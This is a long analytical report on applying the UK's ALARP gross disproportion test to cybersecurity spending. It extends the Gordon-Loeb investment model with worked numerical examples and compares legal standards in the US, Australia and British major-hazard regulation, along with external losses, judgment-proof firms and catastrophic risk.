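The United States is considering the more radical step of dropping its rule that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, which ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. Fingleton notes that a presidential order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission signalled an intention to move away from both ALARA and the assumption that every dose does harm. In 2026 the Commission proposed dropping the rule. Recommendation 8 is much more modest, because British companies would still have to reduce risks already within legal limits until the next measure cost too much for the good it did.

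## One security decision under both rules

The importance of the gross disproportion test depends on how much extra spending it requires. We can calculate this for a single decision by making one small change to the Gordon-Loeb model to include a disproportion factor. The derivation is this report's own, since neither Gordon and Loeb nor HSE combines the two rules.

ALARP covers only harm to people, so suppose the information set is a list of access codes for a chemical plant's control system, which an intruder could use to cause an accident. The numbers are the same as in the earlier class I example, with a vulnerability of 0.5, a potential loss L of $400,000, α = 0.00001 and β = 1, but L now stands for injuries to workers and neighbours instead of lost profits.

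### Putting the factor into the model

Under the economic rule, the firm stops when the next dollar removes only a dollar of expected loss. With a disproportion factor of 10, it keeps spending until a dollar removes only ten cents. For any factor d, it stops where

−S_z(z*,v)L = 1/d

Multiplying both sides by d gives

−S_z(z*,v)dL = 1

This is Gordon and Loeb's own condition with dL in place of L, so the firm is choosing the z that maximises

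[v − S(z,v)]dL − z

A firm under ALARP therefore spends as much as a risk-neutral firm would if its potential loss were d times larger. All the formulas of the 2002 model still apply, with dL in place of L.

This holds only if the whole loss is harm to people. HSE does not apply the factor to the duty-holder's own losses, so a firm that would suffer part of the loss itself should multiply only the rest by d. If half of the $400,000 were damage to the firm's own plant, a factor of 10 would raise the potential loss to $2.2 million instead of $4 million.

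### The example at three factors

The table uses a factor of 1 and HSE's rule-of-thumb upper figures of 3 for workers and 10 for the public. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and has archived the 2001 versions, but it still publishes both figures.

| Disproportion factor | New spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus remaining expected loss | Total cost divided by total benefit |
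|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new spending | $0 | 0.500 | $200,000 | $200,000 | – |
| 1 | $41,421 | 0.354 | $141,421 | $182,843 | 0.71 |
| 3 | $144,949 | 0.204 | $81,650 | $226,599 | 1.22 |
| 10 | $347,214 | 0.112 | $44,721 | $391,935 | 2.24 |

A factor of 10 raises spending about eightfold. Class II gives nearly the same increase at this vulnerability, from $47,123 to about $379,000. But the multiple depends on how much the firm would spend at a factor of 1. If the potential loss were $40 million, the class I firm would already spend about $1.3 million, and a factor of 10 would raise this to about $4.4 million, only 3.3 times as much. If a firm would otherwise spend almost nothing, its budget could grow a hundredfold.

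At a factor of 10, the last dollar spent is ten times the expected loss it removes, but the whole package costs only 2.24 times its benefit because earlier dollars remove more loss. The first dollar removes $2 of expected loss. Someone who saw only the totals could easily conclude that the regulator had applied a factor of about 2.

A disproportion factor of 0.37 would let the firm refuse any dollar of spending that removed less than $2.70 of expected loss. Its first dollar removes only $2, so it would spend nothing and miss a net gain of about $17,000. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document on major accident hazards at sites such as chemical plants, sets a minimum factor of 1 for risks in the tolerable region, because lower values "imply a bias against safety". Gordon and Loeb's model also uses a factor of 1, and their 37 per cent ceiling applies only to total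 spending.

### The price of the bias

On expected value alone, a factor above 1 costs the firm money. At a factor of 2, the firm would spend $100,000 to remove $100,000 of expected loss. At a factor of 3, the total of its spending and remaining expected loss is $26,599 higher than if it spent nothing new, and at a factor of 10 it is $191,935 higher. Raising the factor from 3 to 10 costs another $202,265 and removes only another $36,928 of expected loss.

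These totals treat a dollar of the firm's money and a dollar's worth of injury as equal, which many defenders of gross disproportion would reject. The model can't settle that disagreement, so the case for a higher factor has to rest on other grounds, such as doubt about the firm's estimates or a belief that people who impose risks on others owe them extra protection.

Doubt about the estimates is the easier of these to quantify. Suppose the true potential loss is $4 million, ten times the firm's figure. If the firm spends $41,421, its spending and remaining expected loss total about $1,456,000. If it spends $347,214, the total is about $794,000, so the small budget is $661,000 worse. If the firm's figure is right, the large budget is $209,000 worse. The large budget is therefore better if the chance that the firm's figure is ten times too low exceeds about 24 per cent.

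This supports a factor of 10 less strongly than it seems to, because the firm could choose a budget in between. If there is a 24 per cent chance that the potential loss is ten times the firm's estimate, the average potential loss is about 3.2 times the estimate, so the best factor is also about 3.2. Uncertainty about the loss would justify a factor of 10 only if the estimate were certain to be ten times too low, or if the loss might be even larger than that.

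### A ceiling of d/e

By Lelarge's theorem, optimal spending is at most 1/e of expected loss when the breach probability function is log-convex. A disproportion factor d multiplies the loss L but leaves that function unchanged, so the theorem still applies to dL. The limit becomes d/e of the actual expected loss, which is 74 per cent at a factor of 2, 110 per cent at 3 and 368 per cent at 10. It passes 100 per cent at a factor of e, or about 2.72.

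A firm with a log-convex function may have to spend more than it originally expected to lose, but only above that factor. The factor of 2 that HSE suggested for low risks to the public is below it, and the factor of 3 for workers is just above it.

Most firms would spend less than the ceiling. For class I functions with β = 1, the limit is d/4 of the expected loss, so it reaches 100 per cent only at a factor of 4. The firm in the example spends 72 per cent of its expected loss at a factor of 3, 100 per cent at 4.5 and 174 per cent at 10.

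In HSE's chemical plant example, given in the checklist from UKOPA, the £82,000 limit is the benefit multiplied by 10. This is the same step as replacing L with dL, but HSE applies it to a single all-or-nothing measure. If the company could instead buy protection gradually, and each pound removed no larger a share of the remaining risk than the pound before, the ceiling would apply, and a factor of 10 would never require spending more than £82,000/e, or about £30,200. Beyond that sum, each further pound would prevent less than 10p of harm.

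### More information worth protecting

With a disproportion factor, a firm should also spend on protecting some information that it would otherwise leave as it is. In class I, new spending is worthwhile once the vulnerability exceeds 1/(αβL). A disproportion factor of d lowers this threshold to 1/(αβdL). The table shows the vulnerabilities above which the firm should make new spending, with the same α and L as before.

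| Disproportion factor | Class I (β = 1) | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.70 |
| 3 | Above 0.083 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| 10 | Above 0.025 | 0.005 to 0.97 |

Under the economic rule, a class I firm with a vulnerability of 0.2 spends nothing new, because its first dollar would remove only 80 cents of expected loss. Under the ALARP test with a factor of 10, it has to spend $182,843 to remove $51,716 of expected loss. The cost is 3.5 times the benefit, compared with 2.24 times in the main example, because this firm has no early spending that removes more loss than it costs. For a firm just vulnerable enough for the ALARP test to require any spending, the cost is almost ten times the benefit.

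The change is much larger for highly vulnerable information in class II. At a vulnerability of 0.9, the first dollar spent reduces the expected loss by 38 cents. A factor of 10 counts that saving as $3.80, so the firm has to spend about $1.27 million instead of nothing, which is more than three times the entire potential loss. This spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 90 per cent to about 24 per cent and removes about $265,000 of expected loss.

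Gordon and Loeb's advice to concentrate on information of middling vulnerability therefore depends on both the factor and the choice of class II. At a factor of 10, class II spending is highest at a vulnerability of about 0.93, not near the middle of the range. A regulator who used a high factor would be telling firms to spend the most where protection is least effective. If the information is that hard to protect, the firm might do better to remove the danger, for example by disconnecting the control system from outside networks, but the 2002 model doesn't include that option.

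### A factor that falls with the risk

So far the factor has been the same for every dollar, but HSE wants it to rise with the risk. The COMAH guidance refers to the initial level of risk, which suggests fixing the factor before the firm buys anything. An inspector who reassessed the risk after each measure would instead use a smaller factor each time.

Suppose the factor starts at 10 and falls in proportion to the chance that an attack succeeds. The firm in the example would then stop spending at about $171,000, when the factor had fallen to 3.7. It would spend about half as much as it would if the factor stayed at 10. The proportional scale is only an illustration, since HSE admits in its guidance that it is unclear how the factor should change with risk.

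HSE also describes the factor in the intolerable region as very high or infinite. In the model, each further dollar removes some of the remaining risk but never all of it, so no amount of spending could satisfy an infinite factor. The firm could comply only by giving up the activity.

### Packages and single measures

In the smooth example, the firm decides about each dollar in turn. Real measures have to be bought whole, and whether one passes can depend on what the firm compares it with. Suppose the storeroom company stocks explosives, has three locks that cost $7,000 and remove $16,000 of expected loss, and can also hire a night guard. The guard would stop three out of four burglaries that would otherwise succeed, whatever locks are on the door.

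| Comparison | Yearly cost | Expected loss removed | Cost divided by benefit | Verdict at a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with the original door | $30,000 | $15,000 | 2.0 | Hire the guard |
| Guard added to the three locks | $30,000 | $3,000 | 10.0 | The company may refuse |
| Guard and three locks as one package | $37,000 | $19,000 | 1.9 | Hire the guard |

The guard looks worthwhile in the package only because the locks are such good value. It also looks worthwhile by itself, but only until the company fits the locks, which provide most of the same protection for much less money. The company has to fit the locks anyway, so the middle row gives the useful comparison.

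Official guidance doesn't settle which comparison to make. ONR weighs the cost of "a further safety measure" against the risk that measure removes, which supports using the middle row. But it also expects companies to consider a site's overall risk. HSE's withdrawn guidance told inspectors to judge every option, or combination of options, against the same baseline, and to require all those that were reasonably practicable. Read literally, this would force the company to hire the guard. HSE presumably meant the common baseline to make comparisons between rival options fair, not to justify adding poor measures to good ones.

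The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry and its regulators, recommends looking at a whole facility where appropriate, instead of at individual elements, to make decisions more proportionate. A view of the whole site can reveal that a safeguard against one risk increases another. But a test based only on total cost and total benefit would often require more spending. In the access-code example, the firm stops spending at $347,214 when the factor of 10 is applied to each additional dollar. If the factor were applied to the total, the firm could refuse a package only if it cost more than $1.9 million.

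A company can also avoid a measure it ought to take by packaging it with a worse one. At a factor of 3, the storeroom company has to fit the fingerprint lock, which costs twice its benefit. But if it proposed the lock and the guard together, they would cost $34,000 for a benefit of $5,000, a ratio of 6.8. The company could then claim that the whole proposal was grossly disproportionate and adopt neither.

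Both problems disappear if the company compares every possible package and chooses the one with the largest value of

d × expected loss removed − cost

The formula from the start of the section, applied to whole packages at a factor of 3, gives the three locks a score of $41,000. Leaving out the fingerprint lock lowers the score to $39,000, and adding the guard lowers it to $20,000, so the company should fit the three locks and do without the guard.

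The comparison also works when measures are useful only in combination, as with the five servers and an intruder who looks for an unsecured one. Securing only the first server has no benefit, so no disproportion factor can justify it, but securing all five passes even at a factor of 1.

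## Where cybersecurity law sets the balance

Lawmakers and courts have not settled on one disproportion factor for deciding how far organisations must go to protect computers and data. American law on personal data comes close to a factor of 1. Australia's law on critical infrastructure uses the British phrase "reasonably practicable" but gives no factor. In Britain, the gross disproportion test also applies to the computers that run chemical plants, although inspectors look mainly for recognised safeguards.

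### Reasonable security in the United States

Many American statutes require organisations to keep personal information reasonably secure, but most leave them to work out what that means. For reasonable care in general, judges have a well-known formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while the man in charge of it was away. Judge Learned Hand suggested that the owner should be liable if

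B < P × L

Here B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability that the barge breaks away and L is the loss if it does. (Hand's L is the loss itself, which Gordon and Loeb call λ.)

Read literally, the Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole risk, so it fits only a precaution that removes the whole risk. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), from an American legal research institute, adapts it to personal data by comparing only what changes:

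B2 − B1 < (P × H)1 − (P × H)2

H is the size of the harm. Subscript 1 refers to the organisation's existing controls, and subscript 2 to the alternative or additional ones. Security is unreasonable if a further control "would burden the information steward and others by less than" it would benefit "the claimant and others". The "information steward" is the organisation that holds the data.

The Sedona test is the economists' marginal rule with other people's losses included. Suppose a breach of a clinic's records would cost the clinic $1 million and its patients $9 million, and the chance of one is 5 per cent a year. A control that halves this chance would save the clinic $25,000 a year and its patients $225,000. If the control costs $200,000 a year, a clinic that counts only its own losses will refuse it, but the refusal is unreasonable under the Sedona test. If it costs $300,000 a year,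 the clinic may refuse. Under HSE's method with a factor of 3, the clinic would have to buy the control at any price up to $700,000 a year.

With a factor of 1, the result is also the same whether the clinic subtracts its own savings from the cost or adds them to the benefit, whereas under the British test that choice can change it.

The Sedona test counts other people's burdens as well as their benefits. For example, encryption can hide an attacker's traffic from the defenders, and slow access to records can lead staff to share them informally. But the test counts only harm for which the local law gives a remedy, and American courts disagree about whether distress and loss of privacy qualify. If $6 million of the patients' $9 million were distress that the local courts did not recognise, the $200,000 control would be worth only $100,000 and the clinic could refuse it.

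The burden of proof also differs from *Edwards*, where the mine owner had to show that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. In an American negligence case, the injured party normally has to show what reasonable care required. In 2016, a company lost its claim against a hacked service provider because it had produced no evidence of the industry's usual standard. The Sedona Conference would shift the burden to an organisation that had left out a customary control. The organisation could still win by showing, for example, that the control would have cost at least as much as it was worth. Following custom would be weaker evidence that an organisation had taken reasonable care, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt worthwhile controls.

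HSE considers a company's ability to pay irrelevant. The Sedona test takes it into account indirectly, by counting the public benefit that would be lost if a control forced the organisation to cut its services. A poor organisation that provides a valuable service might therefore be excused from a control that a less useful organisation would have to adopt, even if doing so put it out of business.

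The test is only a proposal, but some federal law resembles it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat weak security as an unfair practice only if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court interpreted this as requiring a cost-benefit analysis that includes the probability and expected size of the harm. In 2018, another appeals court overturned an FTC order that required the company LabMD to have reasonable security, because the order gave courts no standard for judging whether the company had complied.

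### Australia's critical infrastructure duty

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers assets such as energy and telecommunications systems. The Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure Protection) Act 2022 amended it to require operators of designated assets to adopt and comply with a written risk management programme. The programme must identify hazards, including cyberattacks, that pose a material risk to the asset. It must also "minimise or eliminate any material risk" of such a hazard occurring and limit the damage if one does, both "so far as it is reasonably practicable to do so".

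A draft of the duty used "reasonably possible" instead of "reasonably practicable", according to a submission from the Australian Logistics Council (ALC) that complained about the cost of complying. The final wording leaves more room for cost, since a measure can be possible but far too expensive. In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith similarly called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible".

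No court or official guidance appears to have settled whether the Australian duty includes a gross disproportion test. The provisions that create the duty do not mention one, but Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 requires duty-holders to consider whether the cost of a measure is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". One could argue that Parliament would have repeated those words if it had wanted the same test for infrastructure. One could also argue that it intended the test to apply, because it chose a phrase whose meaning in safety law was already familiar.

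Ministers writing detailed rules under the infrastructure Act must consider operators' costs and the "reasonableness and proportionality" of the requirements. That suggests a more even balance, but it limits what ministers may require and does not define the operator's own duty. An operator therefore can't safely assume a disproportion factor of 1, and a regulator would have trouble defending a factor of 10.

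Any factor would also be hard to apply, because the duty concerns a hazard's impact on the asset and the Act puts no money value on, for example, a day without electricity. Wider harm matters more directly when officials intervene. They can order an operator to correct a programme whose deficiencies pose a material risk to national security, defence or "the social or economic stability of Australia or its people".

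The Act lets ministers make rules that leave operators with much less need to estimate the chance of an attack. An operator normally has to consider how likely a hazard is before deciding whether the risk is material, but the rules can declare a particular risk material. They can also declare that a particular action is enough to minimise that risk, and they can adopt published security frameworks, including the Essential Eight, a set of basic controls from the Australian Signals Directorate.

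### Computers that control major hazards

In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) require operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. HSE interprets this as a duty to reduce risk to ALARP. The government policy paper *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, updated in April 2026, treats the regulations as health and safety regulations under the 1974 Act.

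In March 2017, HSE published OG-0086 (also known as OG86), its operational guidance for inspectors on the cybersecurity of industrial control systems. HSE's *Cyber security* page explains that these systems include the computers that run a plant and those that shut it down in an emergency. HSE regards their security as "part of the overall safety of plant and equipment". Under COMAH, it is not concerned with information on corporate networks. An inspector would therefore be concerned about the accident that the stolen access codes in the previous section could cause, regardless of what the codes were worth to the company.

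Inspectors use the guidance as a benchmark of good practice. An HSE presentation by Purewal, *Cyber Security*, says that following it is one way to demonstrate ALARP and that it aims for simple good practice where the risk is highest. HSE tested the guidance in inspections between November 2017 and May 2018. HSE's *Cyber security trial inspections report* gives the results as levels of compliance under four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting incidents and limiting their effects. These levels measure how much of the expected practice a site has adopted, not how often an attacker would cause an accident.

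Numbers play a much larger part in assessing ordinary plant failures. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), an industry guide, assumes that a company will calculate the overall risk of death for each person who works around process plant before it applies the gross disproportion test. The same test applies to a cybersecurity control, but an operator has no comparable figure for the risk, so it will find it hard to use a calculation to justify refusing the control.

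HSE is changing the benchmark from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems. Two of its principal specialist inspectors, Evans and Buttrick (2025), described the change at an engineering conference in *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*. According to Capula's industry white paper, *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), the new benchmark applies from 1 April 2026 to the COMAH sites that need enhanced cybersecurity. Operators divide their systems into zones, work out how an attacker could use each one to cause an accident, and set the strength of its protection accordingly.

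HSE has not marked the old guidance as withdrawn, and the National Archives hosts it along with other guidance more than six years old. *OG-0086 is being phased out* (2026), a webinar notice from the safety consultancy exida, still described the move as under way in September 2026.

### Why attacks are harder to predict than breakdowns

Capula's white paper includes an example based on TRISIS, a real attack in which intruders reprogrammed the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. In the example, a furnace has three protections against overheating: an automatic temperature control, an alarm for the operator, and an emergency shutdown of the burner.

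Suppose a furnace's temperature control fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the furnace overheats unchecked about once in 10,000 years. But an attacker who gets into the computer used to program the safety system might defeat all three protections together. If this happens once in 1,000 years on average, the accident becomes 11 times as likely. Making the shutdown fail a tenth as often would then prevent 90 per cent of the accidents caused by breakdowns, but only about 8 per cent of all accidents.

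The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1 in 1,000, which nobody knows how to measure well. Engineers can test a thousand identical valves and count how many fail, but attacks on a particular plant are too rare to count. A site with no recorded attacks may be secure, or it may not have interested anyone yet. Unlike a valve failure, an attack may also be timed for when the backup is out of service. A political dispute or a newly discovered software flaw can change the odds overnight. Better defences change them too, because attackers respond, as in Ebel and Mitra's model.

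All three legal standards have this problem because each depends on the probability of harm. That probability is P in the Sedona test, part of the definition of a material risk in Australia, and half of the calculation behind gross disproportion in Britain.

### Fixed lists or rough ratios

One response is to stop estimating the probability and require a fixed list of controls. California's attorney general took this approach in 2016, describing 20 controls from the Center for Internet Security as the minimum for reasonable security. An inspector can check whether remote users need more than a password without knowing how often attacks will happen. A list also gives organisations fair notice of what the law requires, which the order against LabMD did not. And it prevents a company from avoiding a control by arguing that an attack is very unlikely, a claim that is easy to make and hard to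 disprove.

Whoever writes a list of controls still has to judge which ones are worth their cost, and that judgment then applies equally to organisations with very different amounts to lose. The Sedona Conference considers California's list "both cumbersome and static". Attackers can also read a published list and look for what it leaves out.

The Sedona Conference defends its test against a "cynic" who expects judges and juries to plug in whatever probability gives the answer they want. It replies that security specialists have long experience of estimating likelihood, and names five published methods. But naming five methods doesn't show that any of them is accurate. One of the five is the Center for Internet Security's risk assessment method, whose principal author, Chris Cronin, was also a contributing editor of the Sedona commentary. In *What lawyers mean by 'reasonable' cyber security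 controls*, Cronin argues that organisations can use this kind of risk analysis to defend their security programmes as reasonable.

A better defence of rough ratios is that many decisions don't require an accurate probability. Suppose a successful attack on a plant would do £50 million of harm to people, and a control costing £100,000 a year would stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. At a disproportion factor of 1, the control is worth buying if the yearly chance of a successful attack without it is above 1 in 250. At a factor of 10, the threshold is 1 in 2,500. Experts whose estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 can therefore agree to buy the control at either factor. If their estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the ratio would not resolve their disagreement, because the lowest estimate falls below both thresholds and the highest is above both.

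If a regulator instead assumed that the attack would happen, as HSE's 2001 guidance allows in the extreme case, this control would be worth £25 million, or 250 times its cost. Almost any control that had some effect would pass, so the assumption would do little to help the operator choose between them.

Ratios can help with that choice even when the chance of an attack is unknown. If another control costs £60,000 and would stop a fifth of the same attacks, it costs £3,000 for each percentage point of the risk it removes, compared with £2,000 for the first. The chance of an attack affects both controls equally, so the comparison doesn't depend on it. The ranking could still be wrong if one control would only divert the attacker to another way in.

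Hand came to doubt that judges could put real numbers into his formula. In a 1949 opinion he acknowledged its "inherent uncertainties", but still thought it useful for identifying which factor would decide a case. In the plant example, the experts with the wide range of estimates would at least learn from it that they needed to investigate the chance of an attack before arguing about the price of the control.

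Lists and ratios can also work together. Tschider (2023), in *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty*, proposes a legal duty with a "static" part based on industry practice and a "dynamic" part based on the risks in the particular situation. A company would need the usual controls and would also have to deal with any unusual danger it could foresee.

This division makes sense because lists work best against common attacks. Tschider cites an estimate, from an interview with one expert, that 80 per cent of cyberattacks are reasonably preventable. She also points out that persistent, well-equipped attackers can often get into organisations with strong security. The remaining 20 per cent of attacks could therefore cause much more than 20 per cent of the harm. An organisation that such attackers are likely to target needs to consider measures beyond the standard list, even if it has only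 a rough estimate of the risk to guide its spending.

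## Losses that fall on outsiders and catastrophic losses

The result of a cost-benefit calculation depends on which losses it counts. The 2002 Gordon-Loeb model counts only the firm's own losses and excludes catastrophic ones. Gordon and Loeb later added other people's losses with one small change to the formula. Catastrophic losses are harder to add because the result can depend on the worst outcome anyone is willing to consider.

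### Adding outsiders' losses to the model

In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include *external loss*, the harm that a breach does to people other than the firm. Customers might have to deal with identity theft, for example, or other businesses might lose a service they depend on. Call the firm's own potential loss L_P and the outsiders' potential loss L_E. A firm that considers only itself chooses the z that maximises

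[v − S(z,v)]L_P − z

The best spending for everyone together is the z that maximises

[v − S(z,v)](L_P + L_E) − z

The selfish firm stops spending when another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by only a dollar. That dollar would also reduce outsiders' losses, so the firm stops too early. Its choice is still rational, because further spending would cost it more than it saved. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) called this "rational underinvestment".

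The class I firm with a vulnerability of 0.5, α = 0.00001 and β = 1 has a potential loss of $400,000. Suppose outsiders' potential loss is $1.4 million.

| | Firm counts only its own loss | Firm counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| New spending | $41,421 | $200,000 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 35.4% | 16.7% |
| Firm's remaining expected loss | $141,421 | $66,667 |
| Outsiders' remaining expected loss | $494,975 | $233,333 |
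| Spending plus all remaining expected loss | $677,817 | $500,000 |

The larger budget leaves the firm about $84,000 worse off and outsiders about $262,000 better off. It equals the firm's original expected loss of $200,000, so no calculation based on the firm's own losses could justify it.

Lelarge's theorem still applies because, as with a disproportion factor, only the loss has changed. If the breach probability function is log-convex, the best spending is at most 37 per cent of the combined expected loss, which is $331,000 of the $900,000 in this example. Gordon and his three co-authors conclude that external losses raise the best spending by no more than 37 per cent of the expected external loss. In the example, the increase is $158,579, or 23 per cent of the outsiders' $700,000.

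The external loss raises the ceiling on spending by 37 per cent of its expected value, but actual spending can rise by more. Suppose the firm's vulnerability is 0.25, so its first dollar of spending would only break even and it spends nothing. If outsiders also have a potential loss of $400,000, their expected loss is $100,000, and the best spending rises to $41,421. The effect is unusually large because the firm's own loss had already brought it to the point where spending was about to pay. Total spending still stays within the raised ceiling.

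Courts can close part of the gap by making the firm pay for the harm it causes. If the firm in the table had to pay half of the outsiders' losses, its potential loss would be $1.1 million and it would spend about $134,500. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate how large outsiders' losses are and how much of them the legal system makes firms bear. They also extended the 2015 model to allow for attackers who move on to another target. Some of the firm's spending then only shifts the harm to someone else, and counting outsiders' losses could lower the best level of spending instead of raising it.

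### Companies that cannot pay

A court can order a firm to pay for all the harm it causes, but it cannot collect more than the firm owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 liability than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, even though it would not build the plant if it had to pay for all of that harm. It might also spend too little on the plant's safety.

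Suppose an attack is certain and a breach would do $1.8 million of harm, all of it to outsiders. With the same breach probability function and a vulnerability of 0.5, the best spending is again $200,000. Under *strict liability*, the firm has to pay for the harm however careful it was. But a risk-neutral firm that owns only $400,000 can lose no more than that, so it ignores the other $1.4 million of liability and spends $41,421.

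Shavell found that a negligence rule works better. A firm then pays only if it took less than due care, so it can avoid all liability by spending enough. Suppose the courts set due care at $200,000. The firm could instead spend $41,421 and accept a 35 per cent chance of losing its $400,000, at an average total cost of $182,843. That is slightly cheaper, so it chooses to be negligent. A firm that owned more than $450,000 would spend the full $200,000, even though its assets might be only a quarter of the harm. (Like Shavell's model, these figures ignore the fact that spending on care leaves the firm with less to lose.)

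A negligence standard such as the Sedona test can deter firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause. It fails to deter them when the possible harm is so large that due care would cost a firm more than the risk of losing everything it owns.

Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause also have little reason to insure against it. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A risk-neutral firm in that position would buy no cover. Governments can make insurance compulsory, so that the firm pays for the full expected harm through its premium. This works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and adjust the premium accordingly. If it can't, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care, and compulsory insurance could make things worse.

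A government could also require a minimum level of assets, but this might shut out firms that could easily pay for the *expected* harm. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but would cause only about $100,000 on average. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no more money to lose, although imprisonment is costly for society too.

The most direct remedy is to regulate safety itself. If $200,000 is the best amount for a firm to spend on security once everyone's losses are counted, a rule can require the firm to spend that much, regardless of what it could pay after a breach. But the regulator has to know what to require. The firm also pays only for the precautions and not for the harm that remains, so it may still take on a dangerous activity that isn't worth the risk. Shavell thought a combination of policies would probably work best.

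### A disproportion factor as a substitute

A regulator might try to correct underinvestment more simply by multiplying the firm's own loss by a disproportion factor, but this gives the right level of spending only if the factor equals everyone's combined loss divided by the firm's own. The table shows the factor needed for the class I firm, whose own potential loss is $400,000 throughout.

| Outsiders' potential loss | Best spending for everyone | Factor needed | Spending at a factor of 10 |
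|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $41,421 | 1 | $347,214 |
| $1.4 million | $200,000 | 4.5 | $347,214 |
| $39.6 million | $1,314,214 | 100 | $347,214 |

A factor of 10 requires far too much spending where nobody else is at risk and far too little where outsiders could lose 99 times as much as the firm. In the middle case it also requires too much, but spending plus remaining expected loss is about $548,000, compared with $678,000 without a factor, so a crude correction can be better than none. However, a regulator who knew enough to choose the right factor would already know the outsiders' loss and could add it to the firm's instead.

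Limited assets make the factor even harder to choose, because a poorer firm needs a higher factor even when the danger to the public is the same. If a breach would do $1.8 million of harm to outsiders, a firm that can lose only $400,000 needs a factor of 4.5, and one that can lose only $100,000 needs a factor of 18.

British safety law avoids this problem by applying the factor to the harm to people, not to the company's own loss. That harm already counts in full, so a factor above 1 needs another justification, such as uncertainty.

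### Firms that fear ruin

So far the firm has been risk-neutral. Huang, Hu and Behara studied a risk-averse firm in 2008, and Huang summarises their results in *Optimal Investment in Information Security* (2010). The firm should spend nothing if the potential loss is below a certain minimum. Above that minimum, optimal spending rises with the potential loss and can come close to it, but never exceeds it.

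Huang, Hu and Behara's limit is much higher than Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent of *expected* loss. If a firm has a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million, its expected loss is $100,000, so Gordon and Loeb's limit is about $37,000, while Huang, Hu and Behara's is $1 million. Few firms would spend close to that much, but the difference shows how much the limit depends on the assumption of risk neutrality.

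The effect of risk aversion depends on how much of its wealth a firm could lose. For example, a firm might own $500,000 and face a 10 per cent chance of a loss. If its owners have logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion, they consider every halving of wealth equally bad.

| Possible loss | Expected loss | Most the firm would pay to remove the risk | Payment divided by expected loss |
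|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $5,240 | 1.05 |
| $450,000 | $45,000 | $102,800 | 2.3 |
| $495,000 | $49,500 | $184,500 | 3.7 |

Risk aversion works here like a disproportion factor that rises with the size of the loss. The firm would pay only slightly more than the expected loss to avoid losing a tenth of its wealth, but 3.7 times the expected loss to avoid losing nearly all of it.

This reasoning still covers only the firm's own ruin. If a breach would bankrupt the firm, its owners have no further reason to care whether outsiders lose $1 million or $1 billion. A government could apply the same reasoning to the whole country's wealth, but a disaster that cost billions of dollars would still be a small share of it, so the factor would stay close to 1. Risk aversion justifies a large factor only for disasters that threaten much of a society's wealth.

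### When the expected loss has no limit

The expected loss from the very largest disasters may be impossible to determine. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 million, and each successive loss is ten times larger but one-twentieth as likely. These losses add $100,000, $50,000, $25,000 and so on to the expected loss, and the total never exceeds $200,000 however far the series continues.

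If each loss is instead one-fifth as likely as the one before, successive losses add $100,000, $200,000, $400,000 and so on to the expected loss. An analyst who stops at losses of $1 billion gets an expected loss of $1.5 million, and one who continues to $1 trillion gets $12.7 million. The total keeps growing unless something limits the size of the loss. A distribution has a *fat tail* if extreme outcomes remain relatively likely. A fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, but not every fat tail does.

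The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance alone fattens the tail of the probability distribution. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the distant future. They would give up a lot if they might be very poor by then, because an extra unit is worth most to someone who has almost nothing.

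If consumption growth follows a bell curve of known width, the amount people would give up is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it might be greater than they think. Allowing for this gives the curve a fatter tail. As the possible disasters get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises, so the amount people would give up has no limit. More data does not remove the problem, because disasters are rare and any finite record contains few of them. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*.

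Weitzman did not believe that society should spend an infinite amount, so he made the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and tying that level to the value of preserving civilisation. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the analysis has to consider losses of up to 99 per cent of consumption, or up to 99.9 per cent if it is 1,000 times. The answer then depends on a number that nobody knows how to estimate, which Weitzman considered the real problem. He made an exception for risks that can affect only a small part of what people own, and most data breaches fit that exception.

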